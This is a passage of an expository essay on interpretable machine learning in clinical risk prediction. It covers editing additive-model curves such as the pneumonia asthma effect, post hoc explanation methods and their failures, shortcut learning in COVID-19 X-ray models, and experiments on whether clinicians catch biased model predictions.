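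An effect can also move into a pair term. A model with −0.3 on its asthma curve makes the same predictions as a model with a flat asthma curve and an age-and-asthma pair term that adds −0.3 for every patient with asthma. Caruana warns that an edit which only moves an effect is cheating, because it improves the graph without improving the predictions. The GA2M algorithm reduces this risk by fitting the single-input curves first and then fitting the pair terms to what remains. Anyone editing a curve should still check every pair term that includes that input.

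Finally, an edit lasts only until the hospital retrains the model on new records. If patients with asthma still get intensive care, those records will contain the same low death rate, and the negative term will come back unless someone repeats the edit.

### Editing a model with a doctor

In the 1990s, people changed a weight by editing a number in a program. In *Interpretability, Then What?*, Wang, Kale and colleagues (2022) present GAM Changer, a tool they built that shows each curve on a screen and lets the user drag part of it, flatten it, join two points with a straight line or delete it. After each edit, the tool recalculates accuracy for all patients and for those affected. It also lists characteristics that are unusually common among the affected patients and keeps a history in which editors can record their reasons.

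The team trained a new model on the 14,199 pneumonia records and edited it on a video call with a doctor. They deleted the asthma term. The predicted risk rose by 4.89 percentage points between the ages of 86 and 87, so they replaced the curve from 81 to 87 with a straight line to keep people just below the jump from missing out on care. For patients over 100, they replaced the drop in predicted risk with the value for slightly younger patients. This last edit affected 28 of the 5,000 loaded records and turned two correct predictions into false alarms, which lowered overall accuracy by 0.0004. Someone who watched only overall accuracy would hardly notice this edit, or a harmful one of the same size.

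A second model predicted which of 26,564 children at a large hospital would be treated for sepsis. Its curve for body temperature dipped between 103 and 104°F. The doctor suspected that colleagues had waited to see whether medicine would bring the fever down, so treatment for sepsis came too late for the model to count. The team flattened the dip. The doctor thought it "deeply safer" to remove unpredictable behaviour, and imagined having to explain that a child had died because his temperature fell into one of the dips.

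The team also raised the predicted risk for children with very low blood pressure, although many of those readings were probably errors, because the doctor preferred false alarms to missed cases of sepsis. Wang and colleagues point out that the same team would have made different edits for prostate cancer screening, where they consider false alarms the greater danger. An edited curve therefore combines an estimate of risk with a view about which errors are worse, so its output is no longer a plain probability. Hospitals usually express that view through the threshold. If a hospital raises the curves for safety and also lowers the threshold for safety, it counts the same preference twice.

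The sepsis model predicts whether doctors treated a child, and none of these edits changes that. If doctors missed a case, the child's record counts as a negative example, and this would not make any single curve look odd.

People who see the same graph can also disagree about whether to edit it. Wang and colleagues asked seven data scientists to try the tool on a model of loan repayment. The model predicted that applicants with almost no debt were slightly less likely to repay. Five of the seven thought this pattern made sense, since such people may have little experience with loans. Two of those five raised the curve anyway, one of them to avoid punishing people for having no debt. Another participant wanted to ask a finance expert first. One worried that anyone could add whatever relationship they liked, and Wang and colleagues acknowledge that their safeguards can't prevent harmful or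 malicious edits. They planned to adapt the sepsis model for use in a large hospital and track its performance, which would be a better test than accuracy on old records.

### Rules about direction

Editors can also apply a *monotonic constraint*, which requires a curve to move in one direction, so that predicted risk never falls as age rises. GAM Changer and Caruana's 2022 slides both apply it after training by averaging neighbouring values that are in the wrong order. Suppose the age curve is +0.35 for 90 patients aged 95 to 99 and +0.05 for 10 patients aged 100 or over. Both groups then get the weighted average, (90 × 0.35 + 10 × 0.05) / 100 = +0.32. This protects the oldest patients but slightly lowers the predicted risk for the group below them. Wang and colleagues instead raised the oldest group to match its neighbours, which lowers nobody's predicted risk.

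If the same method were constrained so that asthma could only raise the predicted risk or leave it unchanged, it would average the values for patients with and without asthma. The developers centred the term, so that average is zero and the constraint has the same effect as deleting the term. It can keep asthma from lowering the predicted risk, but it can't estimate how dangerous asthma is.

Choosing a constraint requires medical knowledge about the shape of the curve. Both very low and very high temperatures are dangerous, so a rule that risk always rises with temperature would hide the danger of a low one. The choice of tool also matters. In the sepsis model, the doctor rejected a straight line for fast breathing because it would have erased a plateau where many children have asthma or bronchiolitis, which rarely require sepsis treatment. The monotonic tool removed the dips and kept the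 plateau.

### Steps at round numbers

Doctors often start or increase treatment when a measurement passes a round number, and a detailed risk curve can show the effect. In *How Interpretable and Trustworthy are GAMs?*, Chang, Tan and colleagues (2020) fitted additive models to 24,508 intensive care records. The predicted risk of death rose with high blood pressure but dipped near 175, 200 and 225. The researchers think these are treatment thresholds, and that patients just above one did better because doctors treated them more aggressively.

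This is the asthma problem on a smaller scale. A patient with a blood pressure of 201 may have a lower predicted risk than a patient at 199, and a hospital that used the prediction to withhold treatment would remove the cause of the lower risk. The dip is easier to correct than the asthma effect because the curve on either side suggests what the value should be. Asthma is only present or absent, so it has no neighboring values to guide a correction. But smoothing the curve doesn't show the risk without treatment, because many patients on both sides of the dip received some treatment.

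Lengerich, Caruana and colleagues published a study of such thresholds in 2025. *Hidden risk from round numbers in clinical decisions*, a news article about the study, recommends models that reveal and adjust for these effects. It also says hospitals should reassess the thresholds.

A jump at a round number is weak evidence of a treatment effect. Chang and colleagues generated artificial outcomes from a smooth blood pressure curve, so the true curve had no jumps. The EBM and another tree-based method still drew a jump at 225 and a drop at 175. A researcher who finds a jump or drop should therefore check whether doctors change treatment at that value, for instance by comparing how often patients on each side of it received a drug.

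### Models that fit equally well and disagree

Chang and colleagues tested whether different ways of fitting a GAM produce the same curves. Besides the EBM, they tried splines, which are smooth curves, and the fused lasso, which tends to produce flat stretches with few steps. They also adapted XGBoost, a boosting program, so that each tree used only one input. On the real pneumonia records, these four methods had almost the same AUC.

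To see which curves to trust, the researchers needed data for which the true curves were known. They kept the patients' real inputs, treated the curves from one fitted model as the truth, and used them to generate new outcomes. They then fitted each method to these outcomes and measured how far its curves were from the true ones. They did this for five kinds of true curve, each time scoring the methods from 0 for the worst to 100 for the best. The table shows each method's lowest score across the five.

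| Method | AUC on real pneumonia records | Lowest score for recovering true curves |
|---|---|---|
| EBM | 0.853 | 40.0 |
| XGBoost, one input per tree | 0.850 | 60.2 |
| Fused lasso | 0.853 | 64.4 |
| Splines | 0.852 | 3.6 |
| Logistic regression | 0.837 | 0 |

Splines had an AUC within 0.001 of the best, yet for at least one type of ground truth they recovered the curves almost as badly as the worst method. This shows that a high AUC is a poor reason to trust the details of a graph, although the recovery scores are relative and don't measure how wrong a curve would be for a patient.

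Methods that use few inputs create another risk. When two inputs carry similar information, a method that always picks the more useful one may leave the other with a flat line. Chang and colleagues built a version of the EBM that works this way and applied it to records of criminal defendants. It showed almost no effect of race on the predicted chance of reoffending, while the ordinary EBM showed a larger effect and was about as accurate. They warn that the effect may have moved into other inputs, where a reader wouldn't recognise it. The same could happen with asthma, so a flat asthma line, or a model that leaves asthma out, doesn't prove that the pattern is absent.

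Chang and colleagues recommend tree-based methods, especially the EBM and XGBoost. Caruana, a co-author, helped develop the EBM. The overall ranking depends on how they combined six criteria. On the test with known curves, the EBM ranked behind both XGBoost and the fused lasso.

Fitting several models is a sensible way to see which patterns persist. In his 2022 slides, Caruana also advises comparing the graphs with those from other years. The asthma pattern appeared in the rule learner, logistic regression, the 2015 model and the 2022 model, so it is very likely to be in the records, though this does not show what caused it. The details of the age curve are less stable. It ranged from −0.27 to about +0.35 in the 2015 model and from −0.4 to +0.5 in the 2022 model, although both models used the same patients.

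### When there are too many terms to read

The readmission model of 2015 had the same form as the pneumonia model, but it was far too large to read in full. Caruana and colleagues trained it on 195,901 patients with 3,956 inputs each, including test results, drugs and summaries of doctors' notes. It had 4,456 terms, and a doctor who spent one minute on each would need 74 hours to look at them all. Weld notes that the number of graphs in a GA2M can grow with the square of the number of inputs, and 3,956 inputs could form 7.8 million pairs.

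Caruana and colleagues showed the predictions for three patients, with the six terms that raised each patient's predicted risk the most. One patient had a 92.6% predicted chance of readmission, and all six terms were for drugs, mostly ones used in cancer treatment. A doctor could quickly see that this patient was having aggressive chemotherapy.

The six terms on the list are informative, but they account for only about a third of the increase in predicted risk. They add 1.54 to the log odds, which must rise by 4.86 to go from the average readmission rate of 8.9% to 92.6%. The other 4,450 terms account for the rest. Caruana and colleagues say that in practice fewer than 100 terms are often relevant to a patient. Reviewing that many is manageable for one difficult case but not for every patient on a ward.

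They suggest reviewing the whole model by sorting its terms by importance and reading the top of the list. The order depends on how they measure importance. If they use the loss of AUC when a term is removed, a term that affects one patient in a thousand will be near the bottom, even if it is badly wrong for that patient. Sorting by the largest effect on any single patient would move that term closer to the top, but it would also raise terms that are large only because of a few unusual records.

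To find under-triage, a doctor needs to read the terms with the largest negative values as well as those that raise a patient's risk, because an error like the asthma pattern lowers the predicted risk. The readmission model contains a possible example. A few recent outpatient visits raise the predicted risk, but 100 to 200 visits in a year lower it. Caruana and colleagues explain that many of these patients are on dialysis and see medical staff every week. If a hospital used the score to decide who gets follow-up care, it might give less to dialysis patients because their existing care had kept them out of hospital.

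## Can explanations of a black-box model reveal the same errors?

A neural network has no graph of asthma's effect for a doctor to read, so Britton (2019), in *VINE*, a paper on visualising black-box models, writes that the asthma pattern "would have gone unnoticed" in the Pittsburgh network. That is probably too pessimistic, because the researchers could have switched the asthma input on and off and compared the predictions. Many post hoc explanation methods are more elaborate versions of this check. They work best on a table of named inputs, because a tester can check each input in turn. Images and text are harder because there is no list of the features the model might be using.

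### Changing one input at a time

An invented network predicts the risk of death from two inputs:

| | Normal breathing | Fast breathing |
|---|---|---|
| No asthma | 4% | 14% |
| Asthma | 3% | 7% |

The network rates people with asthma as safer, especially if they are breathing fast. A tester who can't see inside it can still calculate the *partial dependence* of its predictions on asthma:

pdp(v) = (1/N) × Σ pred(xᵢ), with asthma set to v in every record

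Here N is the number of patients, xᵢ is the record of patient i, and pred is the network's prediction. If half the patients are breathing fast, the average prediction is 9% when asthma is set to "no" for everyone and 5% when it is set to "yes". The calculation requires only the network and some patient records, and the Pittsburgh researchers had both.

Britton points out that the average can hide effects that differ between patients. If asthma lowered the prediction for half the patients and raised it equally for the rest, the two averages would be the same. Drawing a separate line for each patient avoids this, but thousands of lines are hard to read. The method also creates records of patients who could hardly exist, such as children six feet tall. If a tester adds asthma to the record of someone with perfect lungs, the network may never have trained on anyone similar, and its prediction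 may be unreliable.

### Dividing a prediction among its inputs

*Shapley values* come from game theory, where they divide a team's winnings among the players. In a risk model, the players are the inputs, and the winnings are the difference between the patient's prediction and a reference prediction. For example, if a patient with asthma and fast breathing has a predicted risk of 7%, and a reference patient with neither has a predicted risk of 4%, the Shapley values divide the difference of 3 percentage points between asthma and fast breathing.

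The calculation starts with the reference patient and switches to the real patient's values one at a time, in every possible order. It then averages the effect of each input:

| Order | Effect of fast breathing | Effect of asthma |
|---|---|---|
| Fast breathing first | 4% to 14%: +10 | 14% to 7%: −7 |
| Asthma first | 3% to 7%: +4 | 4% to 3%: −1 |
| Average (the Shapley value) | +7 | −4 |

The two values add up to the 3 points. For n inputs, the Shapley value of input i is

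φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! × (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S and i) − v(S) ]

The sum covers every set S of inputs other than i, where |S| is the number of inputs in S and v(S) is the prediction when only those inputs have the patient's values. The fraction is the share of all orders in which exactly the inputs in S come before i. The notation n! means n × (n − 1) × … × 1. Calculating the values exactly for the Pittsburgh network's 46 inputs would take about 70 trillion predictions for each patient, so the widely used SHAP method approximates them.

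For a patient with asthma, a chart of these Shapley values would have a bar for asthma pointing towards lower risk, and a doctor who saw it would probably have asked why. For a centred additive model with the training patients as the reference, the Shapley values on the log odds scale are the model's terms, so the chart would match the graphs.

The choice of reference group can hide the pattern. Suppose an asthma clinic explains a patient's prediction using its own patients as the reference group. They all have asthma, so replacing their asthma value with the patient's changes nothing, and asthma gets a Shapley value of zero however strongly the network depends on it.

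### A small model around one patient

*LIME* builds a surrogate, a simple model that imitates the black-box model for records similar to one patient's. It makes many altered copies of the patient's record, collects the black-box model's prediction for each, and fits a short linear formula to the results. Copies that closely resemble the original record usually count more in the fit. The weights in the formula are the explanation.

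The invented network has only four possible records. If LIME weights them equally, the best-fitting formula gives asthma −4 points and fast breathing +7, the same as the Shapley values. If a record's weight halves with each altered input, asthma gets −5 and fast breathing +6. Either formula would reveal the asthma pattern, but neither reproduces the network's predictions exactly. The first predicts 8.5% for this patient, while the network predicts 7%.

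LIME usually keeps only a few inputs, so asthma could drop out of its formula for a patient with several more important findings. Deciding which patients to examine is also hard. Britton notes that nobody could realistically debug a model by explaining ten random records out of 100,000. If one patient in a hundred is pregnant, ten random explanations have a 90% chance of including no pregnant patient, which would leave the pattern that Caruana worried about hidden.

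Either method would probably have exposed the asthma pattern to someone who looked at patients with asthma. Caruana's team could correct an additive model by deleting its asthma term, but editing an explanation of a neural network doesn't change the network's predictions. The developers would have to retrain or replace the network.

### Patterns without a name

Suppose a network takes doctors' notes as input instead of a table. It has no separate input for asthma, but the notes mention an inhaler, a wheeze since childhood and visits to a chest clinic. If these details lower the log odds by 1 in total, and the explanation method spreads that effect evenly over ten words, each word gets −0.1, and a reader might not notice any of them.

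Images have the same problem, with far more inputs. *Unbox the black-box for the medical explainable AI* applies LIME and a version of SHAP to medical images by dividing each image into patches and scoring each patch. A *heat map*, or saliency map, scores every pixel. The simplest kind uses the gradient, ∂S/∂x, which measures how much the network's score S would change if pixel x became slightly brighter.

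A gradient can miss an important input. Suppose the log odds of death fall by 1 as an asthma input rises from 0 to 0.5, then stay level. For a patient whose value is 1, the slope is zero and the map leaves asthma blank. *Integrated gradients* deals with this by adding up the slopes along the way from a baseline x̄, such as a black image, to the actual input:

(x − x̄) × ∫₀¹ [∂S(x̄ + α(x − x̄)) / ∂x] dα

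As α goes from 0 to 1, the input changes from the baseline to its real value. In the example, the result is −1, the full effect of asthma.

Even a correct heat map shows only which parts of an image a network used, not how it used them. Rudin reproduces two heat maps of one photograph, one showing the evidence for a Siberian husky and the other the evidence for a flute, and they look nearly the same. A hypothetical network that predicts pneumonia deaths from chest X-rays might learn that over-inflated lungs, which asthma can cause, are associated with survival. Its heat map would highlight the lungs, as a doctor would expect, and might not reveal that the network treats a danger sign as a sign of lower risk.

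### Shortcuts in COVID-19 X-rays

Heat maps are more useful when a model relies on part of an image that has nothing to do with the disease. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2021), in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, investigated networks for detecting COVID-19 on chest X-rays. Developers had often taken images of infected patients from one source and uninfected patients from another, so a network could use any difference between the sources to predict who was infected.

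DeGrave and colleagues assembled two such datasets. The first combined 408 COVID-19 images, gathered from scientific papers and websites, with 112,120 images from one American hospital. The second took both kinds of image from the same region of Spain, which should have left fewer differences to exploit. The networks had AUCs of 0.992 and 0.995 on held-out images from their own sources, but 0.76 and 0.70 on images from the other dataset.

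The heat maps suggested a cause for the drop. They sometimes highlighted the lungs, but also image corners, arrows drawn on the image, and the letters radiographers use to mark left and right. The researchers then trained a generative network to redraw images of uninfected patients so that they looked infected, and the reverse. It altered the lungs, but often the letters and image borders too.

DeGrave and colleagues confirmed the suspicion by editing images. When they swapped the letters between an infected and an uninfected patient's X-rays, the uninfected patient's log odds of COVID-19 rose from −13.86 to −0.01, or from a probability of about one in a million to almost 50%. The infected patient's log odds fell from 10.00 to 4.37, still a probability of nearly 99%. They also tried 1,000 swaps of random patches of the same size. By their reported p-values, none lowered the infected patient's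 log odds as much as swapping the letters did, and only four raised the uninfected patient's as much.

They concluded that only a minority of the networks' performance came from real signs of COVID-19. They also warned that testing at another hospital can fail to reveal a shortcut that works at both. For example, a network can detect a patient's sex from an X-ray, and if more men than women have COVID-19 at both hospitals, using sex as a clue will improve its results at both.

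This is good evidence that explanations can help find faults, though the heat maps were not enough on their own. The external test first revealed the problem, and the edits confirmed it. An earlier study had found that pneumonia models could exploit text on X-rays, so the letters were not a complete surprise. Physics World's *Machine-learning models that detect COVID-19 on chest X-rays are not suitable* adds that the team had to rebuild the models from published instructions because the original researchers hadn't released the trained versions. The results therefore apply to close copies of the published models.

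### Does a heat map depend on the model?

A heat map can look convincing even if it has little to do with the network. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) devised two tests for this in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*. In the first, they replaced a trained network's weights with random numbers, layer by layer, starting nearest the output. This destroys what the network has learned, so a map that stays the same can't reflect that learning.

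In the second test, researchers shuffled the labels of the training images and trained a new network to memorise the shuffled labels. If a heat map of a CT scan looked the same whether the network had been trained on real or random diagnoses, it would explain nothing about the relationship between scans and diagnoses.

Plain gradients and GradCAM, a method that uses the last image-processing layer, passed both tests. Guided backpropagation, which discards negative signals as it traces a score back to the pixels, failed. Its maps hardly changed when the weights were random, and they resembled the output of an edge detector, a simple program that outlines objects without a trained model.

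After the researchers randomised the model's weights, the integrated gradients map still showed the outline of a bird, but the signs of the pixel scores no longer matched those in the original map. The sign matters for under-triage because it shows whether part of an image raises or lowers the predicted risk. Many heat maps display only the size of the effect, so a reader may see a sensible picture and miss that the signs have changed.

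Later work has made the failures less clear-cut. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) found that the results of the weight test depend on the images. Guided backpropagation passed when each picture contained two objects and only one determined the label. *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021) found that methods that use unmodified gradients do respond to random weights, which agrees with the original study. Researchers still use the test. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025), for example, treats low similarity between the maps before and after randomisation as evidence that its maps highlight what the model uses. The test doesn't establish this, since a map can change with the weights and still leave out the most important cue.

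Another way to test heat maps is to compare them with doctors' judgements. Harvard Medical School's *Research suggests that compared with human clinicians, image heat maps underperform* describes a study of seven heat-map methods and ten conditions common on X-rays. Harvard Catalyst's *Approach to demystify black box AI not ready for prime time* reports that the maps located the signs of disease less well than radiologists did, and that some clinical practices already use such maps for quality control. But the comparison with radiologists can't show whether a map that misses the diseased area is a poor map of a good model or an accurate map of a model that relies on something else, such as a letter in the corner of the image.

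### Faults that nobody suspects

Someone testing a model in a hospital usually doesn't know what to look for. To study this situation, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues built models with known faults (*Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, 2022). One task was to estimate bone age from X-rays of the hand. They added a hospital tag to every training image of a child before puberty, so that a network could learn to recognise the tag instead of the bones. In other versions, they used a striped pattern or a blurred background.

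To confirm that a model was faulty, they added the artefact to images that it had placed in other classes. They counted the model as faulty if this moved more than 85% of them into the class linked to the artefact, and as sound if it moved fewer than 10%. Then they compared heat maps on a similarity scale, where they treated 0.2 to 0.4 as weak, 0.5 to 0.7 as moderate and above 0.75 as high. These are the results for the tag on hand X-rays:

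| What the researchers compared | Gradient, SmoothGrad and integrated gradients | Guided backpropagation |
|---|---|---|
| Faulty model's map of a tagged image, and the tag alone | 0.65 to 0.67 | 0.81 |
| Sound model's map of a tagged image, and the tag alone | 0.46 to 0.56 | 0.61 |
| Faulty and sound models' maps of an untagged image | 0.35 to 0.39 | 0.75 |

The maps highlighted the tag when the faulty model relied on it. They also partly highlighted it for the sound model, which did not rely on it, so a highlighted tag is weak evidence of a fault. No method reliably revealed reliance on the blurred background.

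The last row represents a tester who has no tagged images and doesn't know that they exist. The faulty model's maps looked much like the sound model's with guided backpropagation and differed more with the other methods. But a hospital with only one model would have no sound version to compare it with, and a different map of the bones wouldn't lead the tester to suspect a tag.

Once someone suspects that a model relies on a tag, adding the tag to some images and checking whether the predictions change is a more direct test than any heat map. The researchers used this test to decide which models were faulty.

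They also asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine learning model, whether they would recommend a model that identified dog breeds. People who had no explanation and no warning about artefacts gave the faulty model a median rating of 4 out of 5. Those who saw heat maps, concept scores or the most influential training images gave it 3. The explanations made people more cautious, but not enough to reject the model. Among people who had been warned, only those with concept scores rejected it, with a median of 2. The participants were not clinicians judging patients; other experiments have tested clinicians.

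*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) is more hopeful, arguing that some kinds of explanation may be effective for unknown faults. It offers a common scale for comparing them. For text, Adebayo and colleagues cite a similar experiment by Bastings and others in which success depended on the task, the planted signal and the dataset.

Some researchers now check the data instead of the model. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* uses separate networks, each trained to recognise one possible shortcut, such as image sharpness. If such a network can tell a dataset's COVID-19 images from the others, the shortcut is present. The method found sharpness and contrast shortcuts in COVIDx, a public dataset that computer scientists compiled, but not in three datasets that medical professionals curated. It can find only shortcuts that somebody has thought of. *A Pipeline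 for Automated Quality Control of Chest Radiographs* describes a pipeline that gives developers an overview of a large image collection before training and suggests which images a person should review.

### Explanations that disagree

Two explanation methods can give opposite answers about the same patient without either having made a mistake. Suppose a second invented network makes these predictions:

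| | Normal breathing | Fast breathing |
|---|---|---|
| No asthma | 4% | 14% |
| Asthma | 10% | 12% |

For a patient with asthma and fast breathing, changing asthma to "no" raises the network's predicted risk from 12% to 14%, so asthma seems to lower the risk by 2 points. The Shapley value for asthma is the average of this −2 and the +6 effect of asthma in someone who is breathing normally. The result is +2, so asthma seems to raise the risk. A doctor who sees only the Shapley chart would not learn that recording the asthma made this patient less likely to be admitted.

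*The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (2022) reports that 84% of the data scientists interviewed had come across conflicting explanations in their daily work. *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) proposes training models so that explanation methods agree more often. Agreement would reduce confusion, but it wouldn't make the explanations correct. If every method used the asthma clinic's patients as its reference, they would all show that asthma had no effect.

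### Must an explanation be wrong?

Rudin makes a more general objection, which doesn't depend on the faults of any particular method:

1. If a readable explanation matched the black-box model for every patient, it could replace the model.
2. If a hospital still needs the black-box model, the explanation must therefore differ from it for some patients.
3. The hospital can't be sure which patients those are.
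4. The hospital therefore can't trust the explanation for any particular patient, and it can't trust the model on the strength of the explanation.

Rudin illustrates the last two steps with an explanation that agrees with the model 90% of the time and is wrong the other 10%. If 5% of a hospital's patients have asthma, such an explanation could be wrong about every one of them.

An explanation can also match a model's predictions but give the wrong reasons for them. Rudin's example is COMPAS, proprietary software that American courts use to estimate whether someone will be arrested again. Journalists at ProPublica approximated it with a linear model that included race, and concluded that COMPAS depended on race. Rudin replies that COMPAS may have used only age and criminal history, which are correlated with race. In the pneumonia case, a surrogate model might reproduce the network's predictions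 of low risk for people with asthma by using wheezing, and the developers would then try to correct the wrong input.

The argument is strong against surrogates that claim to describe a whole model, but weaker against narrower explanations. The statement "with asthma changed to 'no', this patient's prediction rises from 7% to 14%" is exactly true of the first invented network, but it doesn't replace the network because it covers only one input for one patient. The Shapley values for that patient also add up exactly to the difference in predictions, though they don't show how the two inputs interact.

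A partial explanation of a model can also be useful. *On the practical, ethical, and legal necessity of clinical Artificial Intelligence explainability*, a review of the debate, reports a comparison between such explanations and the ideal gas law, which simplifies how gases behave but still helps people understand them. This is only partly reassuring, because users of a surrogate model rarely know where it fails, whereas physicists know that the gas law becomes inaccurate at high pressure.

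The review also quotes the view that a technical explanation may help manufacturers and auditors but do little for a doctor. An auditor can be wrong some of the time and still find a fault. If DeGrave and colleagues had followed ten clues from heat maps and nine had come to nothing, they would have lost some time editing images but still found the letters. But an auditor who finds nothing suspicious in the explanations has learned much less, because a fault can be present without appearing in them.

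### One patient at the bedside

A doctor deciding whether to admit Margaret can't run experiments on the network. Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam (2021), in *The false hope of current approaches to explainable artificial intelligence*, argue that current explanation methods are unlikely to support decisions about individual patients. They recommend instead validating the model thoroughly on data from inside and outside the hospital that developed it, and they oppose requiring explanations for clinical use.

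A heat map illustrates their argument. If the map highlights the lower left lung, the doctor still has to guess whether the network responded to signs of pneumonia or to something else there. People tend to assume that the network used the same signs they would have used. If the map highlights a corner of the image instead, the doctor has reason to distrust the network but still doesn't know the patient's risk.

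*Beware explanations from AI in health care* takes a similar position. It notes that many medical devices on the American market use black-box models, so a rule requiring explanations would in practice require post hoc ones.

DeGrave and colleagues conclude that explainable AI should be a prerequisite for clinical use. They disagree with Ghassemi and colleagues less than it appears, because they used explanations to audit models before any patient was involved, while Ghassemi and colleagues are mainly concerned with explanations for individual decisions. Requiring the audit is consistent with not showing doctors the heat map.

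Validation alone could have missed the asthma pattern, though, while changing the asthma input would probably have exposed it.

### Concepts and internal features

*Concept-based* methods describe a network in terms that people choose. TCAV, which produced the concept scores in the dog breed experiment, starts with a set of images that contain a concept and a set of images that don't. It finds a direction in the network's internal activity that separates the two sets, then measures how often a small step in that direction raises the score for a class.

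On the hand X-rays, TCAV detected the tag and the stripes when Adebayo and colleagues supplied them as concepts, and it gave fewer false alarms than heat maps. It had difficulty detecting the blurred background even when they supplied it as a concept. When they supplied only other concepts, such as clinical ones, its scores for the faulty and sound models were too similar to tell apart.

A *concept bottleneck* model has two parts. The first estimates concepts such as "fluid in the lung" from the image, and the second calculates the risk from those estimates. If asthma is one of the concepts and the second part is a simple formula, a doctor can see asthma's negative weight and change it, as in an additive model. The first part is still a black box. If it learned to recognise fluid partly from a hospital tag, the tag would affect the risk, but the doctor would see only an estimate of fluid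 in the lung.

Researchers are also trying to find readable features inside ordinary image and language models, without choosing the concepts first. One approach is to train a second network, called a sparse autoencoder, to rewrite the first network's internal activity as a long list of features, only a few of which are active for any one input. People then name each feature by looking at the images or passages that activate it most strongly. In principle, this could reveal a feature that nobody had suspected, such as one that responds to mentions of inhalers and lowers the predicted risk.

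*Explainability and Trust in Deep Learning for Cancer Imaging*, a 2026 review, lists insufficient clinical validation among the main weaknesses of explanation methods in general, along with instability, inconsistency between methods and limited fidelity to the model. A long list of internal features would also be as hard to review as the readmission model's thousands of terms, which at least named the drugs and tests they referred to. The name of an internal feature is a guess, and a hospital would have to check it by changing the feature and observing the predictions, as DeGrave and colleagues did with the letters.

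## Do clinicians catch a model's mistakes when they can see its reasons?

An explanation helps only if someone looks at it and notices that something is wrong. That might be an expert who reviews the model before a hospital uses it and has days to study the whole model. It might also be the doctor at the bedside, who has other patients waiting and sees one prediction for one patient, perhaps with a chart or heat map next to it.

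The Pittsburgh doctors were in the expert's position when they heard about the asthma rule at a project meeting. An expert who reads an additive model sees the asthma term once and can change it for everyone. If one pneumonia patient in ten has asthma, a bedside doctor sees the term in only a tenth of cases. Overruling the software then protects that patient but not the next one, unless the doctor reports the problem. Unlike the expert, though, the bedside doctor can see the patient.

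*Clinician-informed XAI evaluation checklist with metrics (CLIX-M)*, a checklist for clinical software, recommends using explanations of the whole model to find systematic bias. It also warns that the inputs that contribute most to correct and incorrect predictions may overlap. A wrong prediction can therefore come with much the same reasons as a right one and be hard to spot from a single patient's chart. Most experiments still test people who see one case at a time.

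### A biased model with an obvious heat map

Sarah Jabbour, a computer scientist at the University of Michigan, and her colleagues studied this question in a randomised experiment published in the medical journal JAMA in 2023. The participants were 457 hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 American states. They read online descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure, a sudden and severe breathing problem, and judged whether the cause in each case was pneumonia, heart failure, chronic obstructive pulmonary disease (COPD, a long-term lung disease) or some combination of these.

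According to The Hospitalist, a medical news outlet, each clinician first diagnosed two patients without help, then six with an AI model's predictions. The predictions came from a standard model for three of those six patients and from models the researchers had deliberately biased for the other three. The researchers randomly assigned 226 clinicians to see explanations with the predictions and 231 to see the predictions alone.

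One biased model gave a high likelihood of pneumonia to anyone aged 80 or over. The explanations were heat maps laid over the chest X-ray. The University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* shows an example in which the biased model's map highlights the patient's bones instead of the lungs. Bone density reveals age. The researchers intended these maps to look obviously wrong and expected clinicians to notice and ignore the predictions.

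| What clinicians saw | Change from baseline (percentage points) | Diagnostic accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | | 73.0% |
| Standard model | +2.9 | 75.9% |
| Standard model with heat maps | +4.4 | 77.4% |
| Biased model | −11.3 | 61.7% |
| Biased model with heat maps | −9.1 | 63.9% |

The researchers estimated that the heat maps recovered 2.3 percentage points of the accuracy lost to the biased models, with a 95% confidence interval from −2.7 to 7.2. The maps may have had no effect or done slight harm. They may also have had a useful effect, but even a gain of 7.2 points would leave clinicians about four points less accurate than they were without AI.

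Without explanations, most of the loss came from clinicians diagnosing conditions that the patients did not have. The asthma error has the opposite effect, making a sick patient look safe. The experiment is therefore good evidence that clinicians follow a wrong model, but weaker evidence of how they respond to false reassurance.

The experiment was also an online survey in which no patient was at risk. The participants were younger than average, and they made treatment decisions rather than being specialists who might understand the explanations better. Heat maps are also difficult to use, because the reader has to work out why the bones matter. More clinicians might object to a bar labelled "asthma: lowers risk", which states the mistake in words, but the experiment didn't test explanations of that kind.

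Heat maps may also add little when the model is mostly right. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, a systematic review, describes an experiment in which 35 neurosurgeons each read 25 brain scans. They were right 82.5% of the time without the model, 87.7% with its prediction, and 88.5% with both the prediction and a heat map. The last improvement was not statistically significant.

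Some favourable results come from studies that could not have detected over-reliance, which is following a model when it is wrong. *Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening* gave participants only correct advice, so anyone who followed the software blindly would have got every case right. Other studies measure whether people like an explanation. The most rigorous study in the imaging review compared how three kinds of explanation affected understanding, trust and satisfaction among 118 people who were not experts. People can be satisfied with an explanation of a wrong prediction, and more trust then makes them more likely to follow it.

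### Hiding the predictions that are likely to be wrong

If clinicians can't tell which predictions to ignore, the software could withhold the doubtful ones. *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2025) tested this on 259 clinicians in nine American states. The patients again had acute respiratory failure, and the clinicians also chose treatments: antibiotics for pneumonia, diuretics for heart failure and steroids for COPD.

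Each clinician treated three patients without AI and then six with it. Three of those six cases included at least one prediction that the researchers had marked as potentially harmful, nearly always because it was wrong. One group of clinicians saw every prediction. For the other group, the software replaced the marked predictions with a message that "the model defers to you" and showed the rest.

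The researchers compared decisions about the conditions with marked predictions. Without AI, clinicians made the right treatment decision 62% of the time. When they saw the wrong predictions, this fell to 50%, and they treated more conditions that patients didn't have and left more real ones untreated. Hiding the predictions restored part of the lost accuracy. But clinicians who saw the message left significantly more real conditions untreated than clinicians working without AI, especially if they had never used AI in their practice.

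This is surprising, because the message contained no information about the patient. Clinicians in this group had even ticked a box beforehand confirming that the AI might or might not have predicted the condition. Some may still have taken the missing prediction as a sign that nothing was wrong. The experiment doesn't prove this, but it makes it harder to assume that a model does no harm when it gives no output, for example when Epic's sepsis alarm misses a case.

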